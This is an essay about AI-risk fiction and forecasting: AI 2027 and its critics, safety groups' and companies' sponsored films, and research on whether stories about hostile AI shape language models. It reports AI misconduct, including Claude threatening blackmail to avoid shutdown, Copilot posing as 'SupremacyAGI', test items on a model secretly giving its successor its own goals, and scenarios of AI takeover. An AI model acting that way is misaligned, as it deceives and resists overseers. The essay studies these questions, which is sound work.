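The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part quickly and roughly. It replied that the curve was never meant to apply to sloths, that progress might really be speeding up, and that its preferred second model depended less on the curve. titotal thought the second model was in some ways worse, because it reused the curve and added more guesses. titotal also showed that a graph the project had shared online, in which new AI results seemed to fit its prediction, didn't come from either model. The project apologised for the graph and made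 several corrections. That July, partly because of the corrections, Lifland moved his own estimate for when AI would match top experts at nearly everything from 2031 to 2033. He still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

Another critic, Steve Newman, questioned how fast the final stage before superintelligence would go. The team estimated that researchers working without AI help would need about a hundred years for this stage, and expected AI to shorten that to a year or so. Newman argued that a single bottleneck would ruin the schedule. If AI can't speed up 2% of the work, that 2% still takes two years. The team endorsed an answer from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that once AIs are better than the best humans at every research task, none of the work has to wait for a human. He agreed that it might still have to wait for computers to run the experiments.

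None of these arguments required a change to the story, because its dates hadn't come from the model. The serious errors titotal found in the calculations therefore didn't show that 2027 was wrong. But the model had made the story look better supported than it was. People who saw a thriller with five technical appendices would naturally think the appendices had produced the plot, and very few would read the code to check.

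### A date in the title

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted readers to hold them to the dates in *AI 2027*, whereas nobody holds Harms to the 2039 setting of *Crystal Society*. They wanted this because checking dates is how readers can tell good forecasters from bad ones, and they even took bets. They will pay one sceptic $100 if AI doesn't reach their standard for a superhuman programmer by the end of 2028. A second sceptic will win $100 if *AI 2027* proves less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, and will pay only if it proves at least as accurate.

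The title of AI 2027 made the date its most visible prediction. In November 2025, its authors added a note to the foreword saying they didn't know when human-level AI would arrive. They wrote that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median here is the date by which a forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be some other year.

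Delays that are individually unlikely can produce this gap. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and a public backlash each have a 30% chance, a story made of likely events will leave all three out. But the chance that at least one happens is 66% (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), so the real date will probably be later than the story's.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the team began the first draft, 2028 at publication and the end of 2030 by January 2026. That winter, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) objected that several newspapers had exaggerated the delay by comparing the team's old most likely year with its new median, and had presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The complaints were fair, but the team's choice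 of title had made the confusion almost inevitable. Lifland acknowledged that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team anticipated.

### Comparing the story with events

The authors have publicly graded their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

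| What the story predicted | What happened, by the authors' account |
|---|---|
| A top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | A lead of two months at most |
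| AI automates much of programming in early 2026 | Very accurate |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

Harms had predicted one of these misses. Soon after publication, he objected that the story had one company clearly in the lead instead of several racing close together. The team replied that most industries have a leader, but events have so far supported Harms.

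The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider's tally from April 2026, gave results similar to the forecasters' own grading, which may have been generous. It listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The rest were just emerging or too early to test. Its compiler thought the risks were arriving sooner than the abilities that were supposed to cause them.

The story's dates began to look much more plausible in November 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the speed-up caused by AI is five months ahead of the story. All the team's forecasters now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI good enough to replace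 its human researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Even the boldest version of their updated model had given less than a 4% chance to such a large speed-up by November. So after more than a year of revisions, the model missed a development that the story got roughly right. Critics had mostly expected slower progress than either the story or the model predicted. Marcus thought the story's timeline was too early by years, if not decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many sceptics remain, but also that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

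People will judge the whole scenario by its date, which is the easiest part to check, but a correct date would be little evidence for the rest of the story. If a company automates its research in 2027, many people will decide that the authors can predict the future, and may become more confident about the bioweapon, for which there would be no new evidence. If the company takes until 2029, others will mock the title and ignore a danger that was only two years late. Kokotajlo expected this, and told Sun that 2027 would be "a mess" because people would criticise the team for whatever it got wrong.

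### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which openly recommends a course of action. Alexander calls it "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario starts in much the same world as *AI 2027*, but the American government makes only good decisions. Other countries behave as the authors think they really would, and try to cheat when it is in their interest.

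In the late 2020s America and China agree to regulate AI together. Neither trusts the other, so they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and put the chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous. In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human experts. They keep these AIs under guard and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Meanwhile the economy grows so fast that the yearly payment to each American citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

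A policy paper could have listed the same rules, but Lifland said before the release that writing a scenario forces the team to work out what every rule would have to be and how each country would respond. The story assumes a wise American government, so the team can examine whether the plan would work if somebody adopted it, but can't show that anyone would. Alexander jokes about this, calling the prosperous middle of the story the team's "pleasant fantasy".

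Plan A is openly a recommendation, so it avoids the criticism that *AI 2027* hid what its team wanted. It also gives readers a future to hope for, which Shepherd thought most stories about AI lacked. But it could make *AI 2027* look less neutral, because the same team has now published a disaster scenario followed by its own remedy. A hostile reporter could present the first as a sales pitch for the second. By November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues were calling for a pause across the industry, followed by the kind of international agreement that Plan A describes.

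The team clearly thought about its reputation. Alexander writes that it moved a section on dividing up the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement, because the section might put off policymakers in Washington. Although he wrote some of Plan A, he isn't listed as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss it freely with less risk of bad publicity for the team. Wildeford would recognise both decisions as attempts to save weirdness points. The decisions may not save many, because the epilogue is public and a reporter would look there first for something strange.

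### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares separated the story from the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Most of the book argues that a superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Three chapters in the middle tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that made it and eventually wipes out humanity.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the outcome of its story about an AI called Sable as predictable but not the route, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. The story therefore doesn't risk the embarrassment of a missed date, but because nobody can check it against events, it also can't earn the credibility that *AI 2027* is now gaining. A reader who finds the plot far-fetched can reject it and still consider the argument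 in the other chapters.

At least one reviewer, Watkins, liked the Sable chapters best but aimed his jibe about science fiction at the whole book, not just those chapters.

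## Paid storytelling by safety groups and AI companies

*AI 2027* and the stories by Yudkowsky and Harms were published under their writers' names, so readers who found them strange at least knew whose ideas they were. When an organisation pays other people to tell its story, the audience may feel tricked if it learns about the payment. That damages the organisation's reputation for honesty, and a reputation for dishonesty is harder to repair than one for being odd.

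### The Terminator problem

AI safety groups became interested in new stories partly because journalists kept associating their work with *The Terminator*. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute said in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". In July 2026, WTOP News' *AI might be watching you* still began a guide to films about AI with *The Terminator* and its director's complaint that he had warned everyone in 1984.

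Many researchers and writers dislike the comparison to *The Terminator* because they think it gives the AI the wrong motive. They worry about an AI that feels nothing about people but finds them in its way. The journalist Kelsey Piper complained on a podcast about fictional robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". Researchers and writers also don't want listeners to associate the danger with a time-travelling killer cyborg. Yudkowsky has said that people on every side of the debate are annoyed with journalists who illustrate each article with the film.

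The blogger skluug (2022), who quotes both of them in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, points out that the films' account of the AI's motive matches theirs. In the first film, a military AI called Skynet decides that all people are a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. It never expresses hatred. This is quite a good example of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reason to resist being switched off, because an AI that is off can't achieve anything. The films are less accurate about the war that follows, in which humans have a reasonable chance, so an honest advocate might say that the real danger is "worse than Terminator".

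skluug also makes an argument about trust. If an advocate says that AI risk is nothing like the film and then describes machines exterminating humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the advocate is hiding something. skluug suspects that advocates deny the resemblance mainly to avoid sounding silly, and calls this dishonest, although not deliberately so. They would be giving up some trust in order to look more serious.

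Matthew Yglesias, whose podcast question Piper was answering, agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He suggests that researchers who are asked whether the danger is like the Terminator reply "Basically!" and explain that the worry is Skynet, not androids with shotguns. He also likes the politics of the third film, in which the heroes have blown up the company developing Skynet but only delayed it, because rival armies still want such systems.

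Because the films annoy AI researchers who aren't worried about AI, Yglesias infers that they help the people who are. That doesn't follow, since a film can frighten people and mislead them at the same time. A BBC article he quotes compares *The Terminator* to *Jaws*, which gave many people a false idea of sharks.

Both writers are right about the plot, but Javorsky's institute had to put up with a picture. Skynet starts its war offscreen, so the picture editor uses the android, the part everybody agrees is unrealistic. Advocates can follow Yglesias's script in conversation, where they have a chance to explain what they mean. Even then, an engineer or an official is probably more likely than a student to decide that the speaker isn't serious.

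### What safety groups pay for

The Future of Life Institute first paid for hopeful fiction. In its 2022 Worldbuilding Competition, teams invented futures in which AI had gone well. One team imagined an AI that shares out goods fairly, and another imagined digital nations without territory. That year the institute also helped to launch a contest for television pilot scripts set in a positive future. In the winning script, the first murder in a generation shakes a town where AI serves everybody equally. In another script, AI has moved heavy industry off the planet. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* presents *Star Trek* as the model. The institute later paid for darker work too, including through the prize that *Writing Doom* won.

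Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026), published on 12 May, recommends a $250,000 grant to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". The lead investigator is Romain Vakilitabar, and the collaborators include the organisation PopShift. The summary does not specify whether the storytellers will be screenwriters, journalists or documentary makers, so the grant may not produce fiction.

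Safety groups also pay for online videos, most of which are non-fiction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator, which planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established video makers. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, Hank Green's popular science show, got 1.8 million. Whether the two paid videos were good value depends on the fees and on how much of each video people watched.

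The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced video makers, required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, such as extinction or automation at work. One fellow had previously made TikTok videos about books.

Some of these video makers are moving towards fiction. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. It then got 10 million views. He has since turned to narrative videos, some of which show how a superhuman AI could take over. He says that telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". That may be good advice for a video maker, but a hostile reporter would want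 to quote it.

### Google's films and the XPRIZE

AI companies and their investors make the same complaint about Hollywood and have more money to act on it. In 2025, Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* announced that the company would commission short films with Range Media Partners over 18 months and hoped to turn some into features. In the first, *Sweetwater*, Michael Keaton plays a man who visits his childhood home and finds a hologram of his dead mother, a celebrity. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* connects the film with "generative ghosts", the digital copies that some people now make of dead relatives.

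In March 2026 Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, launched the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million contest for optimistic science fiction films. Its backers include Google and the investors Cathie Wood and Ben Horowitz. In Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026), Diamandis says he wants to "flood" YouTube with positive visions of the future. He believes that growing fear of AI will lead to serious social unrest.

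The winner, *The Gifted*, is about an 11-year-old who recreates his late mother's voice and personality in code. The AI spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everybody. Google has now backed two films about an AI version of a dead mother. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) reports that the judges chose the film from more than 2,500 entries.

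Most of the Future Vision XPRIZE money is a $2.5 million equity investment in a feature film, so the investors can share in any profits (Mega, 2026, *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*). The five finalists each received $100,000 in cash, a total of about $200 per entry. For that money, the sponsors got more than 2,500 filmmakers to imagine a future that people would want, though nearly all of those filmmakers earned nothing.

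| Project | Who pays | What they pay for | Is it fiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding Competition, 2022 | Future of Life Institute | Imagined futures in which AI goes well | Yes |
| Television script contest, 2022 | Future of Life Institute and partners | Pilots set in a positive future | Yes |
| AI Narrative Project, 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 to involve storytellers in mass media | Not specified |
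| Work with video makers | ControlAI | Sponsored videos, two of which had 3.4 million views between them | No |
| AI on Screen, 2025 | Google | Short films | Yes |
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | Google and technology investors | Trailers, short films and one feature | Yes |

A viewer who watched the winning television pilot and *The Gifted* without credits would find it hard to tell which one a safety group had paid for. The institute, Google and Diamandis all praise *Star Trek* and start from the belief that films about AI are overwhelmingly grim.

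That belief may be exaggerated. For Future of Being Human's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think*, Andrew Maynard used an AI assistant to classify 169 films from 1927 to 2026 in which AI is central to the plot. He found that 32% associated AI with a dystopian future, 22% with a future much like the present and 12% with a gradually improving one. The dystopian share has fallen over time. Maynard acknowledges that the categories are subjective. The percentages also give *The Terminator* the same weight as a film hardly anybody watched, so the public's picture of AI could still be mostly grim. If hopeful films exist but few people remember them, paying for thousands of hopeful trailers won't help much unless one becomes famous.

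### Which side the press called propagandists

Reporters were often amused by the companies' efforts. Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative* said that Google wanted everyone to "stop worrying and learn to love artificial intelligence", and that *Sweetwater* sounded like an episode of *Black Mirror* without the cynicism. The Los Angeles Times named the company in its headline, *Google-Backed Film Presents a Softer AI* (Wong and Lee, 2025). An impressed analyst told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Google was going further than product placement by helping to produce films that would carry its message.

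Fortune's *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) was mostly neutral about the XPRIZE. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Technologie und Zukunft* was sarcastic about "tech bros" who want nicer stories about themselves, and reminded readers of what Google and Meta had once promised the world. Neither article called the contest propaganda.

Chip.pl's *Propaganda dostała filtr beauty. Influencerzy straszą Chinami za pieniądze branży AI* (2026) used the word "propaganda" for a campaign that wasn't presented as fiction. Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund with about $140 million, had been paying people with large social media followings to promote American AI, at about $5,000 for a TikTok video. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In a sample script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying hard to overtake America and might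 take her data. Asking a real person to present an invented discovery as her own is closer to fiction than the science programme that ControlAI sponsored.

The safety groups drew milder criticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a speaker who arrived at the Frame Fellowship's closing event on inline skates in a "muscle tank", so its readers may well have found the movement odd, but it didn't call the videos propaganda. The harshest language came from opponents. David Sacks blamed the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers" for a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home.

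Reporters most strongly criticized the campaign with scripts and a hidden funder, while they joked about the openly sponsored films. That suggests they object to concealment more than to a sponsor with an obvious interest, though these few articles don't show how the press as a whole sees either side.

Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from both sides has done harm by polarising the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as a side to join or oppose.

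### What sponsors tell the audience

IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some of the Build American AI posts were labelled as ads but didn't make clear who paid for them. Some influencers turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China or didn't want to turn videos about their daily lives into political messages.

Other campaigns disclosed even less. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, used tracking links in posts to identify more than 80 people on X who had probably been paid to promote articles, mostly without saying so. Most of the articles favoured the AI industry, and some attacked "AI doomers". Three argued for caution, so the industry may not have been the only client. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales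 while attacking AI critics* identifies the group behind the investigation, the Midas Project, as a watchdog concerned with AI safety. The group has a side in this argument, but it published its data for others to check.

The XPRIZE was much more open. The page for Moonshots, the event where the finalists competed, lists the backers and judges and gives the reasons for seeking optimistic stories. Cathie Wood appears on both lists, but people who later watch the feature version of *The Gifted* in a cinema won't have read the page.

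How much a writer or presenter can refuse to say also matters. Green took ControlAI's sponsorship for *SciShow* and still told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers who discover the payment have less reason to feel cheated if the presenter disagrees with his sponsor in public. The Frame Fellowship chose the subject of most of its fellows' videos, but this restricted them much less than a script would.

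Google's restriction is less obvious. In its announcement, the company invites stories about "emotional and ethical dilemmas" from people with a wide range of views. But Sean Douglas, who wrote *Sweetwater*, said Google was looking for stories that were "not doomsday tales about AI". A sponsor can produce a one-sided collection just by choosing which writers to pay, even if each writes exactly what they want, as Douglas may have. The Future of Life Institute's contest for television scripts was just as selective, although the institute openly asked for a positive future in the rules.

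In Green and Brock's experiment, described earlier, labelling a story as fiction did little to weaken its influence, so disclosing a sponsor in a film's credits may not weaken the film's influence much either. If viewers forget the sponsor as easily as Appel and Richter's readers may have forgotten their source, they may discount the film when they leave the cinema but partly believe it two weeks later.

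In both experiments, however, readers were not told who had paid for the story. A better test would show *Sweetwater* to four groups. Researchers would tell one group nothing, another that Google paid for it, and a third that a safety charity did. The fourth would learn about Google's funding only a week later, as if a reporter had uncovered it. The researchers would then ask everyone what they thought of AI and how much they trusted the sponsor. The fourth group matters most because it would show how much trust a sponsor loses by not disclosing its funding.

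Not disclosing paid videos also gets riskier as a campaign grows. If each undisclosed video independently has a 2% chance of exposure, a campaign of 50 has about a 64% chance of at least one exposure (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). One discovery could also lead to others, as it did for the Midas Project through shared tracking links. A safety group that wants people to believe its warnings for many years has more to lose from exposure than a company promoting one sale of chips.

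### Torres on the selling of longtermism

Naming the sponsor doesn't help if the sponsor leaves out part of what it believes. Émile Torres accused longtermists of such omissions in a 2022 Salon article, *Selling “longtermism”*, which criticises their marketing in general rather than their fiction.

Torres's best evidence is a 2019 forum post in which William MacAskill compared a strong definition of longtermism, that we should be most concerned about long-run outcomes, with a weaker one, that we should be particularly concerned about them. MacAskill thought the stronger view was probably right, but he chose the weaker as the definition, partly because it would appeal to more of the public and more policymakers, and because he thought that acting on it would achieve most of what longtermists want.

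Torres also criticises *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book for general readers. In a paper the year before, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves had suggested that the Milky Way could hold some 10<sup>45</sup> digital people, conscious beings living in computer simulations. Yet the book barely mentions digital minds. When a reader asked about this online, MacAskill replied that he had really wanted to discuss it but didn't have space. Torres suspects he thought the topic would sound too weird.

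MacAskill's reply about space is the closest to a direct answer on that point. In an NPR interview that mentioned Torres's criticisms, he also used the phrase "attacking a straw man". The evidence about the definition is fairly strong, because it comes from MacAskill's own post. But he explained his reasons on a public website, and politicians often campaign on the part of their views that most voters share. The evidence about the book is much weaker, since authors leave things out for many reasons. Torres also speculates that Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six because the figure would alarm donors without making them despair, but the article offers no direct evidence of this motive.

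The criticism still matters for fiction because it shows how Wildeford's advice about weirdness points can look from outside. Torres sees keeping strange ideas in the background as concealment. *AI 2040: Plan A* moved its section on the galaxies to an epilogue, which gave a critic in Torres's position a better headline, that the section describes what the writers want and would rather officials didn't read. Moving strange ideas to the background this way lowers the risk that a movement looks odd but raises the risk that it looks manipulative.

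### Films the movement doesn't have to buy

Studios are already making films that criticise the technology industry, without money from safety groups. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* stars Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman during the days in 2023 when OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated him. In the trailer, according to ABC Audio's *Andrew Garfield is Sam Altman in 'Artificial' official trailer* (2026), a colleague warns Altman that ChatGPT can manipulate people, and he answers that he is aware. Mother Jones treats *Artificial* and *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's new film about Mark Zuckerberg, as signs of how far the public has turned against technology companies. Chow's *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Time, 2026) suggests that the films could hurt the industry's plans for AI, or backfire on Hollywood.

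The industry's money could affect which films reach cinemas. In June 2026, Amazon's studio dropped *Artificial*, a nearly finished film about Sam Altman. Knapp (2026), in *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*, notes that Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI a few months before. Amazon said only that another studio would serve the film better. Bleeding Cool's *Artificial* (2026) mentions reports that Amazon disliked the film's portrayal of Altman and Elon Musk, but also that test audiences disliked the film. Even if Amazon was protecting its investment, it didn't suppress the film, which another distributor, Neon, picked up the following month and will release on Christmas Day.

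These films benefit from their independence, which a film paid for by the movement would lack. If a safety group had commissioned *Artificial*, OpenAI could dismiss it as an attack by its opponents, but Guadagnino and Neon have their own reasons for wanting people to see it.

But *Artificial* seems to be mainly about whether we can trust Altman. A viewer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needs a more honest chief executive, whereas many safety researchers think that an honest one could also lose control of a superintelligent AI. A safety group might therefore want to pay for a film about that danger, but it would be expensive. The XPRIZE investment in *The Gifted* is ten times the Future of Life Institute's grant to the AI Narrative Project, and it is going to a filmmaker who made the original short alone.

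Advising a studio would cost much less. Plausible Studios, a group of writers who have worked in AI, advises film and television producers and also writes its own stories. Willis Ware advised the writers of *WarGames*. An adviser can't control the script, but can at least explain why switching the AI off might not work.

Yglesias's suggestion is even cheaper. He imagines a hit film of Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots obey three laws that prevent them from harming people. Reporters would have an excuse to explain why such laws wouldn't work, and some of the audience would read the articles. The nuclear freeze movement did something similar with its discussion guides for *The Day After*. A safety group could still write a guide for *Artificial*, which goes into wide release on 8 January, provided the group says who wrote it.

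## Whether stories about hostile AI affect AI models

Warner worried in 2020 that a plot might give someone the idea for a bioweapon. A newer objection is that stories in which AIs turn on people might teach AI models to do the same, because developers train the models on huge amounts of text, including novels, film summaries and forum posts. The movement would then be helping to cause the disaster it warns about, and critics could make that accusation even on weak evidence.

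### How a story could change a model

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains how developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues. It has to work out who the murderer is to predict the end of a mystery novel, and imitating the blogger helps it continue a blog post. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model to play one character all the time, usually a friendly assistant.

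The model can still slip into other roles. In February 2024, users told Microsoft's Copilot chatbot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required them to worship it. The chatbot played along and told one of them to kneel and beg for mercy.

Pretraining also teaches a model how AI characters tend to behave. If the AIs in its training text mostly lie and resist being switched off, a model told "You are an AI" may do the same, especially in a situation that post-training didn't cover. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alex Turner, now at Google DeepMind, described this concern in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025).

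Text other than fiction could also have this effect. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment with a model trained on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt identified the model as Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic reported a more worrying case, in which Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research during training, probably because its training text included the published transcripts.

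### A test with small models

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of the idea, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed nearly everything about AI, about 9% of the total. Others got ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and makes either the bad decision or the good one.

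The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model must design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
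| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| The same kind of documents added only near the end | 67–74% | 42–43% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |

Ordinary writing about AI does seem to make models somewhat worse. Post-training reduced the gap between the first two models from 14 points to 6, so it removed more than half of the effect but not all of it. (The right-hand column is for models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

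The third row is surprising because the model with extra bad examples ended up better than the one with ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen a lot of it early on. But the harm lasted when they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining.

The effects of post-training can also wear off. In a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the study, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that some models returned to roughly their original rates of bad choices after harmless further training on coding and quiz questions.

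The study's models were far smaller than the leading ones, their post-training was fairly simple, and choosing between two answers is much easier than running a company's computers. Two public models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the bad action only 8% and 13% of the time, presumably without millions of documents written specially for them. They differ from the study's models in other ways too, but their scores suggest that a developer using ordinary training text can get well below 34%.

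The study also doesn't show how much of the harm came from fiction, because the researchers removed news and technical research along with science fiction, and the documents they added were a similar mixture. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an estimate that about a third of the 170,000 or so books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction, but most novels have no AI in them.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

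Anthropic has made the strongest claim about fiction. Its paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's blackmail threat, in the experiment that Spartz turned into a popular video, mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the experiment put Claude in charge of a company's email.

They think Claude treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as we would expect if it had partly stopped acting as the character it was trained to be.

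The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on new stories about admirable AIs. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents also persisted through later training.

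This is good evidence that stories can improve a model, but much weaker evidence that older stories caused the problem, because training can correct bad behaviour whatever caused it. To test the cause directly, Anthropic would have to train a model without the science fiction and repeat the blackmail experiment. The researchers also brought bad behaviour close to zero without stories, using a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas.

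### Who got the blame

The explanation became simpler as it spread. On X, Anthropic traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include news and research as well as fiction. In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) told Euronews readers that fictional stories online were the cause. Neither version makes clear that the researchers mainly blamed a gap in the company's own training.

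Elon Musk soon wrote "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added "Maybe me too", as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Maybe me too’*. A commenter on Turner's essay had predicted in 2025 that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against "silly doomers". But Futurism's *Blame Game* criticized Anthropic, for blaming everyone who had ever written about AI going wrong.

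One joke by Musk probably did little harm to anybody's reputation, but it shows that giving up fiction wouldn't protect the movement from this charge, since Yudkowsky's warnings about AI are mostly non-fiction. To avoid blame entirely, safety researchers would also have to stop publishing research on how AIs might deceive people.

### Stories written for models

Some people said the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* might cause what it predicted. The project's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, says that if stories about bad AIs make AIs bad, stories about good AIs should make them good, so anyone who is worried could supply a million stories about helpful AIs.

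Scott Alexander, who helped write the reply, thought this was a joke. Then Aaron Silverbook asked for money to do it, and Alexander's grant programme gave him $5,000 for about 5,000 novels. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes Alexander's account. Silverbook's project is called Hyperstition, a word for fiction that helps bring about what it describes.

An AI wrote the novels. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Silverbook explains that the books retell famous plots with an extra character. For example, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". The project then generated 40,000 shorter stories about angelic beings who always help humanity. The beings have a made-up symbol instead of a name, so a model has no bad stories to associate with them. A developer can train a model on the stories and then tell it that it is one of these beings.

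Tice and colleagues tried both kinds of story on their small models. The angel stories helped a little, but both kinds did much worse than the short documents about AIs making difficult choices. One of the researchers estimated that the stories contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave as the short documents do, because the rest of the text is scenery, plot and other characters. The short documents also resembled the test questions more closely. In *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook says he is "a bit more pessimistic" about using fiction to shape an AI's character. He suspects that the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to shape models.

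Anthropic had better results, perhaps because its models were larger, or perhaps because its stories describe the AI's thoughts and the reasons for its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, 2026) compares training AI on stories about hostile AI to raising a child only on tales of human wickedness. This comparison makes the case for better stories sound more settled than it is. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* estimates that between one and ten people work full-time in this research area.

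Other campaigners have copied the method. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* offers $5,000 in prizes for prompts that an AI turns into stories or essays about AIs that protect animals and digital minds. The organisers plan to offer the collection to AI companies, which can refuse it. Giving companies that choice seems much safer for a movement's reputation than the plan in the title of Silverbook's grant page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. Unlike people who watch Google's hopeful films, who know they are watching a film, chatbot users would have no way of knowing that a campaign had tried to change the chatbot's values, and they might well object even if the values were good.

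### What this means for a writer

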